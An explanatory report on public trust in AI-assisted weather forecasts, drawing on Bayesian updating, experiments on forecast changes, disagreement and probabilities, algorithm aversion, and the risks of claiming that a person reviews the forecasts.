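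The label probably matters less when users already know the service issuing the forecast. In the stock-market experiment, the AI model had no institution behind it, while both versions with analysts carried Goldman Sachs's name. The Met Office's name would appear on its app whether or not a forecaster had checked the number. Users who have relied on that name for years may find it reassuring enough, or may assume that somebody checks everything. Either way, a line about human review would add less than it would for an unknown start-up. Logg and colleagues' point about decades of familiarity with computer models supports a similar conclusion, since machine forecasts are less novel in weather than in most fields.

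A family may receive one evacuation order in twenty years, so they can't judge from experience how accurate such orders are. In this respect they are more like an investor with a one-year forecast. The small penalty that Stradi and Verdickt found for analysts who used AI is therefore more likely to appear in warnings of rare, severe weather than in daily temperature forecasts. A service that starts using AI to prepare evacuation warnings should test its announcement of the change before the hurricane season, including a version that states exactly what the forecaster decides.

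## How errors, changes and explanations alter trust over time

Most experiments on advice measure trust within a single session. But a gardener with a weather app sees a new forecast every day, finds out the next morning whether it was right, and adjusts her opinion of the app accordingly. How quickly her opinion changes depends on her initial opinion and how firmly she held it.

### How experience changes a belief

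Statisticians can describe her belief with two numbers, as if she had seen *a* correct forecasts and *b* wrong ones. They call this belief Beta(*a*, *b*), and her estimate of how often the forecast is right is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each new correct forecast adds 1 to *a*, and each wrong one adds 1 to *b*.

Suppose the gardener knows little about AI and starts with a Beta(2, 2) belief about the AI forecast, as if she had seen it succeed twice and fail twice. She has used her familiar forecast for years, so her belief about it is Beta(80, 20). Both forecasts are then right on 8 of the next 10 nights and wrong on the 11th.

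| | AI forecast | Familiar forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| After 8 correct forecasts in 10 | 10 ÷ 14 = 71% | 88 ÷ 110 = 80% |
| After one further miss | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% | 88 ÷ 111 = 79% |

After ten nights, the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 9. The AI forecast then loses almost five points for the extra miss, while the familiar one loses less than one. She applies the same rule to both forecasts but has less evidence about the AI forecast, so each of its results counts for more. Someone watching her might mistake this for prejudice against AI.

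A fifth of British adults told the Met Office they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, and they may hold weak beliefs like hers. If the AI forecast is right on 90% of nights and the familiar one stays at 80%, she will rate the AI forecast higher after about 12 nights. A neighbour who also starts at 50% but is much more certain, with a Beta(50, 50) prior, will need about 300 nights.

Pope, Buontempo and Economou (2017), in *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value*, used a Bayesian model to study how users judge a climate service. They concluded that users may need 30 or more forecasts to find out what a service is worth to them. Their result comes from a calculation about generic users, not an experiment, and it doesn't concern AI. But the Met Office cites the paper as a reason to think experience could change the public's view of AI forecasts.

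Ten forecasts are too few to judge accuracy. A forecast that is right only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of being right on at least 8 nights out of 10, but only about a 2% chance of being right on at least 24 out of 30.

A user can check thirty forecasts of overnight lows in a month. Checking a similar number of seasonal forecasts takes 30 years or more, according to a conference abstract by Pope, Buontempo and colleagues (2017), and for warnings of rare floods the wait is closer to decades than to a month. Pope and colleagues argue that a service can shorten the wait by showing users clearly and honestly how accurate it has been. The Met Office already runs upgrades alongside its existing system before they go live, so it could publish an AI model's record before anyone had to depend on the model.

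The Beta calculation counts every error equally, although a missed frost kills seedlings and a false alarm means the gardener takes ten minutes to cover them with fleece. It also assumes that the gardener knows which model made each forecast and that the service never replaces that model.

### Forecasts that change and forecasts that are wrong

When a forecaster overrides a number that users have already seen, the forecast changes, and some forecasters fear that this reduces trust. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

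*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports three experiments with a total of 683 students, who advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each round, the students saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, and made a decision before learning how much snow fell. They lost 2 points for closing a school, or 6 points for keeping it open if at least six inches fell. They could earn cash for the points they kept.

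After each outcome, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. In the table, "right" means Tuesday's forecast matched the snowfall exactly, and "wrong" means it was off by two inches and on the wrong side of the six-inch line.

| Forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
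| Steady and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Forecast errors lowered trust by about 0.4 points in every experiment, while forecast changes lowered it by 0.14, 0.20 and 0.35 points. The third experiment is the fairest comparison because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch line. In the first two, all the errors crossed it but only half the changes did.

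Participants trusted a forecast that changed and proved right more than one that stayed the same and proved wrong, though in the third experiment the difference could easily be due to chance. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to keep a forecast consistent.

That comparison assumes the change is an improvement, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Suppose that either the old forecast or her new one will turn out right, and *p* is the chance that it is the new one. Using the third experiment's figures, changing the forecast earns an average trust of 3.21*p* + 2.89(1 − *p*), and keeping it earns 3.11*p* + 3.70(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.89, so if she cared only about trust, she would have to be nearly 90% sure that her new forecast was right before overriding a published number.

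A service shouldn't adopt that rule, since it would often leave people with a forecast the service's own staff thought was probably wrong. But it explains why cautious forecasters hold back, and why the National Hurricane Center's preference for gradual changes isn't foolish.

A later experiment suggests that changing a forecast may reduce trust less when the forecasts are real, or may not reduce it at all. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) gave 398 students the same task with 130 pairs of forecasts from a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. These forecasts changed by up to eight inches and missed by up to ten. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Each extra inch of change reduced those odds by about 8%, so changes slightly increased trust, which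 the researchers had not expected.

The researchers suggest that a change alerted people to the uncertainty. The storm may also have mattered. Its expected snowfall mostly grew from one day to the next, and the researchers reversed 19 pairs of forecasts to get enough that went down. All four experiments used psychology students at one American university, whose decisions about closing schools were hypothetical. Across the experiments, errors damaged trust, and changes did less harm than errors or none at all.

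The students also responded sensibly to the changes. In the three earlier experiments, Tuesday's forecast influenced their own estimates at least seven times as much as Monday's. When Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the schools 9% of the time if Monday's had been the same, and 23% of the time if it had been different. They seem to have taken the change as a sign that the snowfall was hard to predict.

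### When two sources disagree

Forecasters make many of their edits before users see the forecast, so users don't see it change. The gardener may still notice a difference if she has a second app that shows the AI model's unedited output, for example if one app shows 1°C and the other −1°C.

*The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021) tested this kind of disagreement with 349 students and the same school-closure task. The students saw two providers' snow forecasts side by side. Before they knew the outcome, they trusted a forecast slightly less if the other provider disagreed with it (2.95 compared with 3.11), and they were less confident in their own decisions.

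Once participants knew how much snow had fallen, disagreement between the providers had no clear overall effect on trust. Accuracy had a very large effect, with trust ratings averaging 3.51 for correct forecasts and 2.40 for wrong ones. Wrong forecasts were trusted slightly more when the other provider had disagreed (2.49) than when both had made the same mistake (2.31). Matching a popular AI app's forecast therefore gives a weather service no lasting protection against losing trust.

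Disagreement between the providers made people more careful. They closed schools 63% of the time, compared with 57% when the providers agreed, and their own estimates were close to the average of the two forecasts but leaned slightly towards the higher one. A gardener who sees both 1°C and −1°C will probably lean towards covering her plants too, which helps if the forecaster's −1°C is right but creates some unnecessary work if the forecaster's edit was a mistake.

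Nobody told the students why a forecast had changed, why two providers disagreed, or that a person had overruled a computer. These experiments therefore measure how people react to the visible effects of an override. They also measure trust based on the forecast's performance, not the forecaster's motives.

### Losing faith in an algorithm

People may judge a wrong forecast more harshly if they think a machine made it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) compares this to a driver who shrugs off a bad detour that was her own idea, but may stop using a satnav that suggested one.

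The researchers ran five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same thing from the same information. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw their own results, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's, earning a dollar for each of ten that came close enough. They made one choice for all ten, so nobody could switch after a bad prediction.

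In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model forecast more accurately than people did. But participants who had seen the model perform were less confident in it, and less likely to choose it, than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

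Ordinary belief updating could explain part of this. Suppose a participant expects the model to be right 90% of the time but has little to base this on, so her belief is Beta(9, 1). She is much surer that she herself is right 80% of the time, with Beta(80, 20). Over 15 forecasts, the model is right 10 times and she is right 8 times. Her estimates are now 76% for the model and 77% for herself, so she abandons the model even though it has just outperformed her. She updated her beliefs correctly, but she started out expecting too much of the model and being too sure of her own accuracy. A service that advertises its AI forecasts as a breakthrough risks making users expect too much of them.

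Later research doesn't settle how general the effect is, since the studies that Harvey and De Baets examined had mixed results on whether seeing outcomes makes people less willing to use algorithms. In Cillo and colleagues' experiment, people used algorithmic advice more when they were shown accuracy figures, so a summary of an algorithm's full record may harm trust less than seeing its errors one at a time.

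Errors may damage trust less in weather forecasting than in university admissions, because people have seen forecasts fail all their lives. Another failure won't necessarily shock them, unless they expected AI to eliminate errors.

The planned hurricane-alert experiment with the wrong shelter address would be a closer test for warnings. The researchers expect a mistake by an AI system to reduce trust and people's willingness to act more than a mistake by a person would, but they have apparently published no results.

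### What a forecaster can add for users

A forecaster can tell users how uncertain a forecast is, why she expects that weather, and what it means for them. Researchers have tested telling users about uncertainty much more thoroughly than the other two.

In the 2023 experiment, half the students saw only a snowfall figure. The other half also saw the chance of six inches or more, for example "4 inches" with a 30% chance of at least six. Staying open risked losing 6 points and closing lost 2, so closing made sense whenever that chance was above 2 ÷ 6, or about 33%. Students couldn't determine from the snowfall figure alone whether the chance was above that threshold.

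Students who saw probabilities gave average trust ratings of 3.99, compared with 3.82 for the others, though the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04). Errors also reduced their trust slightly less. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 13% with probabilities and 17% without them. Students who saw probabilities also made slightly better decisions. Burgeno and Joslyn think admitting uncertainty makes a forecast seem more honest beforehand and less wrong afterwards. They cite an earlier study of decisions about salting icy roads, in which probabilities also raised trust and improved decisions.

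Probabilities probably have to be reliable to affect trust. In the first of the 2020 experiments, some students saw probabilities between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time regardless of the stated probability, and these probabilities had no significant effect on trust. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from comparing two experiments that also differed in other ways. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026), a Met Office review of 25 years of research found that forecasts with probabilities can support better decisions.

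None of this requires a forecaster, because an ensemble can produce probabilities and software can correct them. If an app shows only "1°C", adding "30% chance of frost" may help its users more than "checked by a meteorologist", though nobody seems to have compared the two.

Forecasters can add more by explaining consequences, because the same probability means different things to different people. An ECMWF article quotes people who chose how likely a gale would have to be before they changed their camping plans. A parent worried about flying branches and small children. Someone who had chosen a high threshold thought holding down the tent could be a family adventure, but admitted that they didn't really go camping. The article suggests that a presenter who knows some people have never experienced a dangerous wind might issue a warning at a probability below 30%. This advice is sensible,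 but the article doesn't test whether such a warning increases trust or gets more people to act.

Giving reasons for a forecast takes little effort and could be useful. A gardener who reads "The cloud should clear by midnight, and then the temperature will fall quickly" can look out at midnight and see whether the forecast is on track. A reason might also make a change easier to accept, for example if the forecaster writes that the cloud is clearing earlier than expected. The school-closure experiments didn't include reasons, so they didn't test whether this works. Researchers have tested explanations on weather forecasters, but these were technical ones about how a model works, such as heat maps of radar images, which are of little use to a gardener.

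### When a claim of review backfires

A forecaster can also give users someone to hold responsible, but a service takes some risk by promising this. Users who read that a meteorologist checks the forecast may trust it too much if she approves everything unread. They are slow to learn this from experience because serious errors are rare. If an app badly misses a frost once in 500 nights on average, a gardener has about an even chance of going a year without seeing it happen.

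Telling users that a person reviews the forecasts may make their reaction to a bad miss worse, because the miss also gives them reason to doubt that anyone checked. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the review is careful, and that a bad miss gets through once in 100 forecasts if it is careful and five times in 100 if it isn't. After one bad miss, the chance that the review is careful falls to 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.010), or 44%. It would take about 39 good forecasts in a row to bring it back to 80%.

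On the other hand, if people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, they might blame a service less for a wrong forecast when they know a person reviewed it. No known experiment has measured these opposing effects for reviewed weather forecasts.

Users may also blame the wrong person. A forecaster who has two minutes for each town can't examine every number properly. If the service puts her name on all of them, users may blame her for a wrong frost forecast that she had no time to check, when the fault lies with the managers who set her workload.

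People who favour disclosure can reply that keeping quiet about AI can also reduce trust. In the experiment on public health messages, readers who learned only afterwards that AI had written a message lost trust in its source. A weather service could lose trust in a similar way if its users discovered its AI model only after a missed flood. In the Met Office's *how forecasting could support smarter weather and climate decisions*, its chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, says that AI forecasts must be "verified, transparent and demonstrably fit for purpose" before the service uses them operationally. Pope, quoted by TechRadar, wants services to demonstrate the value of new methods openly and "in ways that matter to people". Dale and Pope both work for a weather service, and their statements of principle are not evidence that openness will raise trust.

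The objections are strongest against vague claims. "Our meteorologists oversee every forecast" can lead people to expect a check that nobody can carry out, and to feel deceived when they find out. "A forecaster reviewed tonight's frost warning at 6 pm, but the hourly temperatures are automatic" is a much narrower claim. A gardener who reads it knows that a person checked the warning but not the hourly temperatures, so if those temperatures miss a frost, the service hasn't misled her. The service could also publish how many frosts the AI model missed last winter and how many of those the forecasters caught. If they caught none, the service would have to improve the review or stop advertising it.
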